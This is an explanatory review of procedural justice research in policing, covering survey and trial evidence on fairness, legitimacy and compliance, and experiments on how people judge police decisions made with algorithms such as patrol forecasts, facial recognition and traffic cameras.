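# Can procedural fairness legitimate AI decisions in policing?

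## What do procedural fairness and police legitimacy mean, and where does AI come in?

Procedural fairness is how fairly someone makes a decision and treats the people it affects, whatever the result. Criminologists usually call it procedural justice. Since the 1980s they have applied it to the police, arguing that people who feel the police treat them fairly will accept police authority, obey the law and help officers enforce it, even when an encounter goes against them. In 2015 a US presidential task force adopted the idea, making trust and legitimacy its first "pillar" of policing. Police forces have meanwhile begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast crime, match faces, sort calls and draft reports. Psychologists built the theory around people's dealings with other people, such as judges and police officers. Whether it also applies to software depends a good deal on what its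 terms mean.

### The four parts

Researchers usually divide procedural fairness into voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (Tyler, Goff and MacCoun, 2015) defines all four for policing. In a speeding stop, for example, the driver has voice if she can give her side before the officer decides whether to write a ticket. The officer is neutral if he applies the same rule to every driver and goes by the facts, and he looks more neutral if he explains the rule. Respect means courtesy and regard for the driver's rights. Trustworthy motives are the hardest to see, because the driver has to infer whether the officer sincerely wants to do right by the people he stops or has a quota to fill.

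People may also have a voice when the police draw up a policy, for instance at a community meeting, as well as when an officer applies it to them. They can have a say at one stage but not the other, and this will often happen with AI.

### Where the idea came from

The research began in the 1970s with courts. John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a legal scholar, asked American students to imagine disputes and ways of settling them. MacCoun (2005) explains in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* that they compared procedures by who held two kinds of control. Process control is control over the evidence and arguments, and decision control is control over the result. People who bargain keep both. In a trial where each side presents its own case, they give up decision control but keep process control. When an official both investigates and rules, they give up both. A strong majority of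 the students thought the trial was the fairest. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) describe the discovery that started the field, which was that people rate a procedure as fairer when it lets them argue their case, even if the result is poor for them.

Thibaut and Walker argued that people want to present evidence because it improves their chances of winning. That doesn't easily explain what happened in New Jersey in the 1980s, when the state introduced quick, non-binding arbitration for small car-accident claims to relieve its courts. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45% because litigants chose a hearing instead. Their most common reason was that they wanted to tell their side of the story, which they rated as more important than winning.

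In 1980 Gerald Leventhal proposed a different list, with six rules of fair procedure. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) sets them out: consistency across people and time, suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability (some way to undo a wrong decision), representation of those affected, and conformity with ordinary ethical standards. The four-part list that later became standard has no separate entry for accuracy or correctability. That is odd, because in Tyler's interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or courts, the quality of decisions and the chance to correct errors each contributed independently to judgments of fairness. The omission matters more for software, whose error rate can be measured, than for an officer at the roadside.

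Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed the field's dominant theory in a 1988 book reviewing the research to that date. Their "group-value" model holds that people read their treatment as a sign of where they stand in the group. An officer represents the community, so people take an officer's contempt to mean that they do not fully belong to it and courtesy to mean that they do. On this view, voice has value even when it cannot change the decision, because being heard is itself a sign of membership.

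### The claimed chain

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990; later edition Tyler, 2006), Tyler extended the argument from courts to obeying the law in general. He argued that people mostly obey because they believe legal authority is legitimate, and only secondarily because they fear punishment. In his account, fair treatment leads people to see the police as legitimate, which leads them to cooperate and comply. Cooperation includes reporting crimes, coming forward as a witness or joining a neighbourhood watch. Compliance means both doing what an officer asks and keeping the law when no officer is there. The theory appeals to police chiefs because deterrence works only while the police can keep up a credible risk of arrest, which is expensive.

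Tyler's evidence included two rounds of interviews with the same Chicago residents. Their early views of the police and courts predicted their later compliance better than their early compliance predicted their later views. Tyler and colleagues now call the connection "solid". But James Gibson argued in 1989 that people credit an authority with fair procedures because they already regard it as legitimate, and MacCoun thinks the influence almost certainly runs both ways. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Police legitimacy and procedural justice for children and youth*, reviewed 47 studies of young people and found that results differed across studies and countries.

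*Rebuilding trust between police & communities through procedural justice & reconciliation* (O'Brien and Tyler, 2019) reports a 2012 survey of 1,603 Americans that compared how strongly three beliefs about the police were associated with complying with the law, reporting crime, testifying and refraining from private revenge. The beliefs were that the police are legitimate, that they are accurate (they do not make mistaken arrests), and that they deal effectively with local problems. Legitimacy had regression weights of 0.20 to 0.30 on the four outcomes, while neither of the other beliefs had a weight above 0.14 on any of them. If this is right, police may gain more public cooperation from seeming fair than from being believed to arrest the right people.

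### Fair process, fair outcome, good outcome

Procedural fairness is easy to confuse with two other judgments. Outcome fairness, or distributive justice, is a judgment about whether results such as stops and arrests fall fairly on people and groups. Outcome favourability is only about whether the result is good for the person judging it. A guilty driver who gets a ticket receives an unfavourable but fair outcome.

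In his Chicago interviews, Tyler measured outcome favourability, outcome fairness and procedural fairness separately. For people the police had stopped, favourability meant whether the officer had cited or arrested them. Outcome fairness meant how fair they thought the result was and whether their case had received the attention it deserved. Favourability correlated only moderately with the two fairness judgments, at 0.34 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. People can evidently lose and still call the process fair. Outcome fairness and procedural fairness correlated much more closely, at 0.61, and a British study of 819 teenagers, reviewed by Li and colleagues, found no support for separating them. So the theory's distinction between a fair process and a favourable outcome looks firm, but people distinguish less clearly than the theory does between a fair process and a fair result. They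 may infer that a result is fair because the process was, which is a problem if the inference is wrong.

### Perceived and justified legitimacy

"Legitimate" has two meanings. The sociologist Max Weber, whose account opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), used it in the sense of perceived legitimacy, in which a regime is legitimate if its subjects believe in its authority. Philosophers such as John Rawls and Joseph Raz use it in the sense of justified legitimacy, which depends on whether an authority's power is justified or whether it has the right to rule. Philosophers have long disputed what would justify an authority, but nearly all of them agree that people's belief in it is not enough.

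When criminologists measure legitimacy, they almost always measure perceived legitimacy. Tyler and colleagues separate legitimacy, which they define by the public's perceptions, from legality, which statutes and regulations set out, and they note that most people know little about what the law allows officers to do. In one study, people watched videos of police encounters and judged whether the officer had broken the law. Their answers depended more on whether the officer treated the person fairly than on whether the officer had acted legally. But an officer's politeness doesn't determine whether a stop is lawful. Perceived legitimacy can also do harm, because people who feel obliged to obey may follow an order to hurt someone.

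### What police use AI for

An AI tool can play one of three roles in a police decision. It informs when it supplies a lead or record that an officer weighs alongside other information. It recommends when it suggests an action that an officer may refuse. It decides when its output has consequences unless someone intervenes.

Area forecasts predict where crime will occur and recommend where to send patrols. SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* lists the prediction of crime hotspots among the pilots and applications under way in British policing. Person risk scores estimate how likely someone is to offend or be harmed. In a similar practice in the United States, Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass names of interest to local police, who then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime, according to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, which relays September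 2026 reporting by the news site 404 Media.

Face matching comes in two forms. Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist in real time, and an alert in effect recommends that an officer approach someone. Bedfordshire Police in England use vans for it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Fighting crime with code*). Retrospective facial recognition searches a police database for a match to a stored image of an unknown person. Officially it only informs, because a match is supposed to count as intelligence, not evidence, and officers must make further enquiries before they act. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report by British police inspectors on its use. The report found that some investigators did not know this rule, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the match.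 A tool's role in practice can therefore differ from its role on paper, depending on the human reviewer, the officer who must confirm an output before anyone acts on it.

Of the police uses of AI, enforcement cameras come closest to making decisions. Since 2019, New South Wales in Australia has used cameras that detect drivers holding a phone. Staff check the images, but the driver meets no officer and is notified by post. Software also drafts police reports, a use that SPRITE+ Hub lists among those in Britain. A draft only informs decisions, though it may inform everyone who later handles the case. Crime-reporting chatbots take accounts from the public in place of a call handler. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which British members of parliament announced on 25 November, notes that police already use AI to triage non-emergency calls. A system that orders the queue decides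 who waits, unless an operator reviews the order.

### What becomes doubtful

People have no voice before a forecast leads police to patrol their street, and a person whose photograph turns up in a retrospective search usually does not know about the search. Their chance to give their side comes later, when an officer who already suspects them is at the door, or after the fine has arrived. A chatbot looks better in this respect because it lets people write as much as they like, but whether that counts as voice depends on why people want to be heard. If they want process control, as Thibaut and Walker thought, a program that takes in a statement and can change its output because of it gives them that. If they want recognition from a member of their community, as Lind and Tyler thought, it is hard to see what a program can offer unless a person also reads the statement.

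Software does not get tired or take a dislike to anyone, which seems to give it an advantage in neutrality. It can still apply one rule to everybody and make more mistakes about some groups than others, so it helps that Leventhal's list separates consistency, lack of bias and accuracy. The British inspectors found this problem in retrospective facial recognition, which more often wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities. An officer can also explain why he stopped a car, which helps him look neutral, while many models give a score without a reason.

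A camera can show a driver neither respect nor disrespect, and the group-value model gives no clear prediction about such treatment. An officer acting on the software's output can still show respect, but this may do little to make the encounter seem fair. Tyler and colleagues cite research on young people whom the police had stopped repeatedly, who came to see later stops as unfair however the officers behaved. An area forecast that keeps sending patrols to the same few streets could have the same effect even if no officer is rude.

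Motives are the hardest of the four to apply to AI. O'Brien and Tyler say that public reactions depend most on whether people think an authority is sincerely trying to meet their needs and concerns. Software has no sincerity to assess, so people may judge the officer in front of them, the chief who bought the system, or the company that sold it, and their aims may be quite different. The Border Patrol case shows that these judgments can be badly wrong. A driver who gets a polite explanation about a lane change may think well of the officer's motives and never learn that her bank records prompted the stop.

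### Misaligned systems

A system is misaligned when its actual target or its pattern of errors differs from what the law and the public want. Face matching that makes more errors on minorities is misaligned in its errors, though its target is right. The standard example of a wrong target is a model that is trained on arrest records but that police use as if it measured crime.

The number of arrests in a district equals the number of offences multiplied by the chance that an offence leads to an arrest, which depends partly on how many officers are there to see it. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug offences a year, and 10% lead to arrest in the heavily patrolled district but only 5% in the other. A model trained on the resulting records of 100 and 50 arrests will rate the first district twice as risky, although both have the same amount of crime. Next year's arrests will probably be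 about 100 and 50 again, so the forecast will look accurate to anyone who checks it against arrests. If the police shift patrols towards the first district in response, the gap in the records may widen.

None of the four parts of procedural fairness captures this. An officer who patrols the first district on the model's recommendation can listen to people, treat them all alike, speak to them courteously and sincerely believe that he is going where the crime is. The people he stops could give him the highest rating on all four parts.

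## Does fair treatment by officers make people accept police authority?

Most of the evidence for Tyler's chain comes from surveys. In 2003 Jason Sunshine and Tyler published two surveys of New Yorkers, one of 586 people and one of 1,653. They asked how fairly the police behaved and whether people regarded them as a legitimate authority. The answers correlated at 0.62 in the smaller survey and 0.44 in the larger. Researchers have since put similar questions to Nigerian school pupils, Chinese teenagers, Australian Muslims and people in more than twenty European countries. They nearly always find a positive correlation, though its size varies. In the European surveys, from 2010, it ranged from 0.30 in Switzerland to 0.56 in Greece.

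*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) pooled 64 studies with 112,313 participants. Most of the studies were about the police, but some were about courts, prisons and tax offices. The studies measured compliance with the law by past offences, arrests or stated intentions. Most questioned people only once, but a few followed them over time, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

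| Correlation between | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Squaring the correlations shows that perceived fairness shares about 22% of its variation with legitimacy, but only 1% with compliance. Walters and Bolger also estimated how much of the association between fairness and compliance ran through legitimacy, as Tyler's chain requires. In the studies that followed people over time, all of it did. That fits the theory, but the estimates are small. The path from fairness to legitimacy was 0.32 and the path from legitimacy to compliance was 0.22, which multiply to 0.07. Even if both links were causal, raising someone's perception of fairness by a full standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people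 differ) would increase their compliance by only 0.07 standard deviations, which is a weak basis for expecting courtesy to cut crime.

The correlation between perceived fairness and legitimacy may look stronger than it is, because the questions used to measure them overlap. *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy* (Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand, 2019), for example, counted agreement that the police "make fair and impartial decisions" towards its measure of legitimacy. That statement is about neutrality, which is part of procedural fairness, so researchers who correlate such a measure with perceived fairness are partly correlating an opinion with itself.

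### Correlation without an effect

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, restated a more basic objection that they first published in 2017 and that is close to Gibson's. They argue that people's perceptions of fairness and legitimacy come from a lifetime of historical, cultural, neighbourhood and family influences, and that one or two meetings with an officer add little. Someone who grew up trusting the police may therefore consider a stop fair that another driver would find insulting.

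A survey can link perceived fairness to acceptance of the police even when the officer's behavior had no effect on that acceptance. In an invented example, an officer stops 200 drivers and treats them all identically. Before the stop, 100 of them regard the police as legitimate and 100 do not, and the stop changes nobody's mind. When a researcher then asks whether the officer was fair, 80 of the drivers who already accepted the police say yes, compared with 30 of the others.

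In this example, the researcher will find that 73% of the drivers who called the stop fair regard the police as legitimate, against 22% of those who called it unfair. The correlation between the two judgments is 0.50, slightly higher than Walters and Bolger's pooled figure, although the officer's conduct had no effect on legitimacy. Now suppose that a chief sends the officer on a courtesy course, and 140 drivers call the stop fair instead of 110. From the survey, the chief would expect the number who regard the police as legitimate to rise from 100 to about 115, but it stays at 100.

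Real drivers' opinions are surely not so fixed. But a 2018 study by Walters of 1,142 young men with long records of delinquency found the order that Nagin and Telep would expect. The men's belief in the legitimacy of the authorities at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but their perceptions of fairness at 18 did not predict their belief in legitimacy at 19. Young offenders have had more contact with the police than most people, so their opinions may have become fixed earlier.

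Nagin and Telep doubt that a few encounters could change an attitude that took a lifetime to form, and they say critics have misread them as simply demanding more randomised trials. Such trials are still the best way to find out, because assigning the fairer treatment at random spreads people who already trust the police evenly between the groups.

### Scripts at the roadside

Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues, Tyler among them, ran the best-known trial in Queensland, Australia, where police stop drivers at random to test their breath for alcohol. The researchers randomly chose 30 of 60 breath-testing operations and gave the officers a script covering the four parts of procedural fairness. Officers explained that they had picked the driver at random, talked about deaths on the roads, asked for the driver's views and thanked them. At the other 30, officers tested drivers as usual. Drivers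 received a questionnaire, and 2,746 of them, roughly one in eight, sent it back.

Drivers who had heard the script thought the encounter was fairer and had a better opinion of the police in general. The trial therefore supported the idea that an officer's behaviour affects how fair people think the encounter is, which in turn affects their attitudes to the police. It did not track whether the drivers obeyed the law afterwards. In *Can DUI Checkpoints Change Perceptions of the Police?*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, Tyler concluded that trust is more than a by-product of good service or less crime.

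MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried to repeat the trial in Scotland and reported the results in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*. They matched road policing units in pairs and randomly chose one unit from each pair. During a road-safety campaign in December 2013 and January 2014, officers in the chosen units used a checklist of messages to include in every stop and handed out a leaflet. The researchers surveyed drivers before and after the change. Drivers' satisfaction and their trust in the officers who stopped them fell in the chosen units relative to the others. Their views of the police in general did not change.

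The same Scottish trial also produced one of the higher correlations in the literature. *Obeying the rules of the road* (Bradford, Hohl and colleagues, 2015) analysed the answers of 816 of the drivers and reported a correlation of 0.64 between perceived fairness and legitimacy. Yet the trial's checklist, an organised attempt to act on that association, made things slightly worse. This does not refute the link between fairness and legitimacy, because the police force's instructions to its officers never made the stops seem fairer to drivers.

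The researchers held focus groups with the officers to find out why. MacQueen and Bradford's slides, *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, list bureaucratic encounters, resistance within police culture, officers' sense that their own organisation treated them unfairly, and some failures of communication. The researchers also thought it was hard to improve opinions that were already fairly good. They wrote that they had "probably not" replicated the Queensland result.

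### Trained officers and friendly visits

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested intensive training instead of a script. (Telep, with Nagin, doubts the theory.) They chose 120 crime hot spots, which were residential street segments with a lot of crime, in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They matched 28 officers in pairs and gave one randomly chosen officer in each pair 40 hours of training in procedural fairness. For nine months, the trained officers patrolled half of the hot spots, and the others patrolled the rest with instructions to concentrate on crime.

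This trial came closest to testing every step from training officers to changing residents' views. Observers who rode along on 129 shifts, without knowing which officers had the training, scored the trained officers 0.39 standard deviations higher on procedural fairness and 0.51 lower on disrespect. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests. Residents of the streets they patrolled became less likely than residents of the other streets to say that the police harassed people or used too much force, and police recorded 14% fewer crimes there. But residents' ratings of police fairness and legitimacy hardly differed between the two sets of streets.

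The trial found changes in how officers treated people and in crime, but not in residents' acceptance of police authority. If fair treatment reduced crime on these streets, it did so in some way other than the one Tyler proposed, and Weisburd and colleagues concluded that their findings did not support his model. But the trial's limits are reasons not to reject the model outright. The trained officers supplied only about half of the police time on their streets, and the survey questioned any resident who answered the door, including people who had never spoken to a trained officer. The trial was also too small to detect effects much below 0.2 standard deviations.

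The evidence that crime fell is also uncertain. Police recorded fewer incidents, but calls from residents did not fall significantly, and officers who make fewer arrests might also record fewer crimes. However, the fall in recorded incidents was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests in either group, which counts against this explanation.

Peyton and colleagues got the most encouraging result for legitimacy. They recruited 2,013 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, for what looked like an ordinary university opinion survey, then randomly picked half of the households for an unannounced visit from a uniformed officer. The officer began by saying that nobody was in trouble, talked for about ten minutes, asked for views on policing and the neighbourhood, and left a business card with a handwritten phone number. Officers reached 412 of the 1,007 people they tried to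 visit.

Three days later, people who had received a visit rated the police about 7 points higher on a 100-point scale, more than the 5-point gap between white and black respondents at the start. The effect was about 11 points among black respondents and 6 among white ones, and it was strongest among people who had thought worst of the police. It was still present at 21 days, when the surveys ended. These results count against the strict reading of Nagin and Telep, which implies that a single meeting should hardly matter.

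The trial tested whether friendly visits raise police legitimacy. No one was ticketed or searched during the visits, so the trial left out what makes police authority hard to accept and cannot show whether fair treatment helps people accept a decision that goes against them. Peyton and colleagues also did not check whether residents later called the police more or broke the law less. For behavior, they measured only what residents said they would do, which changed less than their opinions did.

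Residents who had received a visit rated police performance higher, although people learn almost nothing about how many burglaries the police solve from a pleasant ten-minute conversation. Support for body-worn cameras, which help the public check on officers, dipped slightly three days after the visit but had recovered by the third week.

Mazerolle and colleagues had found similar results in a 2013 review, *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, which pooled earlier police programmes of this kind. According to Walters and Bolger's summary, the programmes improved perceptions of fairness, satisfaction with the police, and a combined measure of cooperation and compliance, but did not improve legitimacy. Across the trials, then, people's opinion of an encounter is easier to change than their belief in police authority.

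### Stories about traffic stops

Because field trials are expensive and officers do not always do what researchers ask, many criminologists use vignette experiments instead. They write a short story about a police encounter, randomly vary how the officer behaves, and compare readers' ratings. Nivette, Nägel and Stan (2022), in *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice*, reviewed 20 such studies. Stories that changed several parts of procedural fairness at once had fairly consistent effects on attitudes, while stories that changed a single part, such as voice, gave mixed results. Most of the studies compared a very good officer with a very bad one and left out the ordinary officer, so the whole difference could come from rudeness lowering ratings, with politeness adding nothing.

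Random assignment makes sure that readers of the polite version did not, on average, trust the police more to begin with, but it can't stop readers from guessing at details the story leaves out. Someone who reads about a brusque officer may suppose that the driver was aggressive, has a criminal record or was in a dangerous part of town, and may rate the police partly on those guesses. An experiment isolates the effect of fair treatment only if readers of every version hold the same beliefs about everything else, an assumption researchers call information equivalence. They can check it with placebo tests, which ask readers about details that the change in wording should not affect. If the answers differ between versions, the assumption has failed.

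Nivette and van der Vegt (2025), in *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance*, tested the causal link with a representative sample of 2,003 American adults, each of whom read one of twelve versions of a traffic stop. Better treatment went with higher ratings of legitimacy but made no difference to whether readers said they would comply. Placebo tests and readers' written explanations also weakened the claim that better treatment caused the higher legitimacy ratings. Their 2024 draft, *Evaluating the causal mechanisms to police legitimacy and compliance*, reported that a number of people would obey the officer even if they disagreed, because they feared for their safety. If a questionnaire asked only about compliance, these people's answers would be mistaken for acceptance of police authority.

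The pair then repeated the experiment with a representative sample of Dutch residents, in *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026). Better treatment was again associated with higher legitimacy, this time of the officer in the story. But placebo tests showed that the wording had changed readers' beliefs about more than the treatment, so treatment alone may not explain the difference. Many readers also said they would trust and obey the officer regardless of the officer's manner, because that is what people in their society do.

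A further experiment bears on Tyler's claim that process matters more to people than results. In *Police compliance with the social contract as an antecedent of police legitimacy* (2025), 1,356 people read about police who treated people fairly, police who performed well, police who kept within the proper limits of their power, or a neutral comparison. The three kinds of good conduct raised legitimacy by statistically indistinguishable amounts, but fair treatment increased people's willingness to obey more than good performance did. Participants may have inferred one kind of good conduct from another, for example that a courteous force is probably competent, so this experiment is open to the same doubt about information equivalence.

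### The defenders' reply

*Recent publications on procedural fairness* (2017), a reading list, summarizes a 2017 exchange in which Tyler answered Nagin and Telep. Nagin and Telep thought it premature to rebuild policing on the theory that fair treatment makes people accept police authority without firmer causal studies of policing itself. Tyler thought that experiments and other causal studies from different fields were enough to go ahead with reform. The disagreement is largely about whether people judge the police differently from other authorities. If people judge all authorities in much the same way, then evidence from studies of managers or judges also applies to police. But people can usually leave a job, and judges don't stop the same person in the street several times a month, as police sometimes do.

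Some defenders of the theory have looked for the missing causal evidence. In *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, Pósch (2018) analysed the Scottish trial and five online experiments to estimate how much of an encounter's effect on legitimacy passes through perceived fairness. Most of the results fitted the theory, and Pósch again found support for its propositions in a later article. The analysis shows that the Scottish trial can still be informative even though its script failed. However, researchers can randomly assign an encounter but not how people perceive it, so they must assume that no factor left out of the analysis, such as a driver's earlier trust in the police, affects both perceived fairness and legitimacy. Nagin and Telep reject a very similar assumption.

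Defenders can also accept that earlier attitudes matter but deny that they settle everything. In *General Views and Encounter Specific Information* (2026), another vignette experiment, signs of fair treatment had more influence on how people judged an encounter when their general view of the police was poor. The New Haven visits also had their largest effect on people with poor views of the police. If that pattern holds up, fair treatment does the most good among the people the police have the most trouble reaching.

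Nagin and Telep think fair treatment by officers has social value whether or not it reduces crime. By 2020 they found the newer evidence on training and community policing encouraging, but they still saw no demonstration that fairer treatment raises legitimacy and that legitimacy then makes people obey the law. David Thacher reached much the same conclusion in *The limits of procedural justice*. He found the association convincing, but saw little evidence that deliberate efforts at fairness will substantially improve cooperation, or that fair procedures matter more than fair outcomes. Later trials have slightly reduced the doubt about cooperation, at least for what people say they would do, but have done almost nothing to reduce the doubt about whether procedures matter more than outcomes.

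### How much carries over to AI

None of these trials involved a machine, so any lesson for AI rests on analogy. The strongest evidence is also the hardest to apply to AI, because the clearest gain in legitimacy came from an officer talking with someone on their doorstep for ten minutes. A driver who gets a camera fine in the post has no such conversation. When police use an area forecast, officers still meet people, and a well-trained officer might make the encounter go better. But that would improve people's opinion of the officer, and it would not show that they accept the forecast.

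When police forces adopt software, they also tend to introduce the parts of procedural fairness one at a time, so they may offer consistency, a printed explanation or an online complaints form. The trials tested whole packages of good behaviour, and the vignette studies that separated the parts gave mixed results. Nivette and colleagues note that respect is usually more strongly associated with better attitudes than the quality of decision-making is. This is a problem for AI, whose advantage lies in consistency. If the Scottish checklist put drivers off because officers delivered it by rote, a standard paragraph at the end of an automated letter may not do better.

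Pósch's experiments suggested that fair treatment raises legitimacy by giving people a sense of personal power, rather than by making them feel that they belong, as Lind and Tyler's theory implies. An AI system that lets people correct its data or overturn its decisions could give them some power over it. This is one reason for optimism, but the experiments were online and about human officers, so they justify only testing the idea.

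A police force could reasonably cite this literature to predict that people who think an AI-assisted decision is fair will also tend to think it legitimate. But the evidence doesn't justify promising that a fairer process will make the public accept the decision. Even with human officers, making the process fairer increased acceptance in Queensland, failed to do so in Scotland and had no detectable effect in the hot-spot surveys. The further claim that people will then obey the law more is based on a correlation of 0.14.

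## Do people think a police decision less fair when an algorithm makes it?

People may think a decision less fair simply because software made it. If they do, a police force that adopts AI would have to treat people better than before just to be thought as fair. Several research teams have tested this with vignette experiments, which describe the same decision to different readers and change only who makes it. Psychologists studying medicine and forecasting had already found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a program's advice even when it is at least as good as a person's, but the results in policing are less uniform.

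### Searching a person, patrolling a street

Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, gave each of 642 people in the UK one of eight short stories about a police officer's decision. In half of the stories, a sergeant decided whether to stop and search some suspicious men. In the other half, an inspector decided whether to send extra officers to a crime hot spot, which would leave fewer for other places. The officer relied either on personal knowledge and experience or on a new algorithm that combined many kinds of data, and always went ahead with the search or the extra patrols. In the successful versions, the search found items that could be used to commit a crime, or the patrols cut crime in the area by 16%. In the unsuccessful versions, the search found nothing or crime stayed the same.

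Readers then rated the decision. Six questions measured trust, which the researchers defined as confidence that McFadden had acted effectively and appropriately. That is closer to a judgement of competence than to a judgement of whether someone's motives are trustworthy, which is the concern of procedural fairness theory. Three questions measured fairness, such as whether the decision was impartial. Scores on both measures had a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of roughly 0.8.

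Readers trusted the decision less when McFadden used the algorithm, by 0.31 on average. Nearly all of that gap came from the patrol story, where the algorithm lowered trust by 0.60, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. In the search story it lowered trust by only 0.02.

Across all the stories, the success of the search mattered more than the decision-maker. Success raised trust by 0.46, equally for the officer and the algorithm, although the researchers had expected people to care more about results when a machine was involved. It also raised ratings of fairness by about 0.21. McFadden had to choose whether to search the men before knowing what was in their pockets, so finding something could not make his choice more impartial. These readers seem to have inferred a fair process from a good result. Officers whom a system sends to search the wrong people will still sometimes find something,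 and if the police publicise those cases, the public may conclude that the system is unbiased.

According to the article's abstract, people see a decision as less fair when an algorithm makes it, but the analysis does not support that as a general finding. The average fairness scores were 0.03 for the officer and −0.04 for the algorithm, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if there were no real difference. Readers thought the officer's judgement fairer than the algorithm's for patrols (0.13 against −0.12), but thought the algorithm slightly fairer for searches (0.05 against −0.06).

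Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about racial disparities in stop and search and so is less attached to an officer's judgement there. They think a decision about a whole neighbourhood may seem more serious, which would make people want a human to take it. They tested neither idea. Their patrol story also mentioned what other areas would lose, and readers may have wanted a person to weigh one place against another. Whatever the reason, the result is inconvenient for the police, because placing patrols is the use in the experiment closest to what forces in England and Wales do with algorithms.

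The algorithm also never made a decision in the experiment. McFadden acted every time, so readers were comparing an officer who relied on experience with one who followed a program, and the fairness questions were about McFadden. A reader could have thought the program was biased but the officer who trusted it was impartial. That may be one reason the algorithm lowered confidence in the decision more than it lowered ratings of fairness.

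### An officer, a machine, or both

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, distinguished the roles of human and algorithm more carefully. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States and described a public decision made in one of four ways: a human decided alone; a human fully assessed every case and also read the algorithm's assessment; a human usually followed the algorithm and only sometimes looked into the case; or the algorithm decided and nobody could overrule it. Each participant read about the same arrangement in three settings: predicting the risk of violent crime in parts of a city, admitting students to a school, and matching refugees with places to live. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning how any decision turned out.

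| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee matching | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Machine with close human involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human who mostly follows the machine | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Across all three settings, people rated the machine alone as least fair and the machine with close human involvement as fairest. The differences were small, and every average was above the scale's midpoint of 4, so most people found even the fully automatic procedure tolerable.

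In policing, an officer deciding alone scored 4.51 for fairness and a machine deciding alone scored 4.50. The human's advantage over the machine in the pooled figures comes entirely from schools and refugees. Only the machine with close human involvement scored clearly higher in policing, about half a point above the officer alone. The gaps between the other three arrangements were small enough to be chance. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that Americans had lost trust in police officers after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They did not test this, but it would explain why taking the officer out of the decision did not lower the score.

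They also asked how accurate people thought each procedure was. Participants expected a human and a machine working closely together to be the most accurate (5.20 out of 7), and this belief explained much of that arrangement's higher fairness rating. They thought a machine alone was about as accurate as a human alone (4.83 against 4.90), although statistical models usually predict better than people do. So across the three settings, those who disliked full automation did so for some reason other than expecting more mistakes, and the experiment does not identify that reason. The researchers measured beliefs about accuracy instead of assigning them, so this analysis needs the same assumption as Pósch's.

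The arrangement that people liked best requires an officer to make a full assessment of every case, so the software saves no work, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge. A force under pressure to save time will tend to drift towards having officers mostly follow the algorithm, an arrangement that scored 4.74 in policing. Participants in the experiment were told how much checking went on, but the public seldom is. A force may promise close human involvement and deliver less, as British inspectors found with some facial recognition matches. A force also cannot rely on officers' professed doubts about algorithms to keep them checking. In three survey experiments, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues found that law enforcement and legal professionals were sceptical of algorithms but willing to use their advice anyway.

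British and American experiments on area forecasts produced different results. British participants had less confidence in an inspector who placed patrols by algorithm and thought the decision less fair. American participants rated an officer who mostly followed a forecast at least as fair as one who worked without it. The experiments also differed in their questions and samples. British participants judged a named officer's decision after learning its result, while American participants judged a procedure in the abstract. Both samples consisted of paid online volunteers, but 68% of the British sample were women and 63% of the American sample were men, and women in the American study gave lower fairness ratings than men. Neither sample represents its country, so these results don't establish that Americans accept predictive policing and the British do not.

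### Compared with which officer?

If people judge a machine against the officer who would otherwise do the job, their opinion of the machine should depend on who that officer is. Miller and Keiser (2021) tested this with traffic enforcement in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*. They started from the theory of representative bureaucracy, according to which people view a public service more favourably when its staff share their background.

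In December 2019, researchers showed 394 Americans, 116 of them Black and 278 white, a made-up news story about a town with a dangerous junction. The town could post a police officer there or install a red-light camera. Everyone read the same story, accompanied by a photograph of either two Black officers or two white officers. According to *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, Université Laval's summary of the study, 59% of Black respondents who saw white officers preferred the camera, against 43% of those who saw Black officers. When the comparison included fairness as well as preference, the figures were 69% and 45%. White respondents answered much the same whichever photograph they saw.

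Among Black respondents who saw white officers, 36% ranked the likelihood of a search among the two things that mattered most in judging whether policing was fair, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers. A camera cannot search a car, so part of its appeal may have been that it removes a dangerous encounter with police, which has little to do with how it makes decisions. Software that sends more officers to a street would create more of these encounters.

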